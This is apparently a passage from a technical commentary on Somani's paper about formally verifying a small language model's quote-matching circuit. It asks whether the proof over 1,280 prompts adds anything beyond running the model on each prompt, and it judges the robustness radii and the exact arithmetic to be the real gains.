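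### Could one simply run the 1,280 prompts?

Somani accepts that the decisions on all 1,280 prompts could be found by running the model on each one, and describes the corresponding result for the small model as mainly a check that the extraction and encoding worked. According to the paper, verification also provides edge witnesses, exact invariance relations, continuous radii, explicit counterexamples, and a traceable path from the model's weights to exact arithmetic.

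Enumeration also provides part of this list. One can find witnesses for an edge by cutting it and running the same prompts again, which takes 3,840 further evaluations for three edges. Checking invariance only requires comparing recorded decisions. Running every prompt will find any mistake the circuit makes in D.

The radii add a guarantee that runs alone cannot give, because no number of runs can test every perturbation in a ball. They require very little beyond the runs, since with two candidate tokens they are the recorded margins divided by a constant. The guarantee comes from this algebra, not from a solver's search. Encoding a single prompt in full for the solver took about 494 seconds, so encoding the whole list would have taken about a week.

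Exact arithmetic is the other real addition, because it gives margins that one can compare with the rounding error of any machine.

Somani's reply is therefore right about the radii and the exact arithmetic, but its points about edge witnesses and invariance do not answer the objection. The radii matter most in practice to a user who expects disturbances at the final residual and can limit their size. A user worried about rewritten prompts gains more from a longer list of prompts.

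The objection would be much weaker if the proof covered more prompts than anyone could run. The quote circuit may allow this. If the program reads only the opening quote, the final residual depends only on the kind of quote and its position. With two kinds of quote and 1,024 positions in the model's context window, 2,048 evaluations would cover every text in which the rule finds the right quote (or a few times as many if the tokenizer has several tokens for the same quote). One would still have to prove for which texts the rule finds the right quote.
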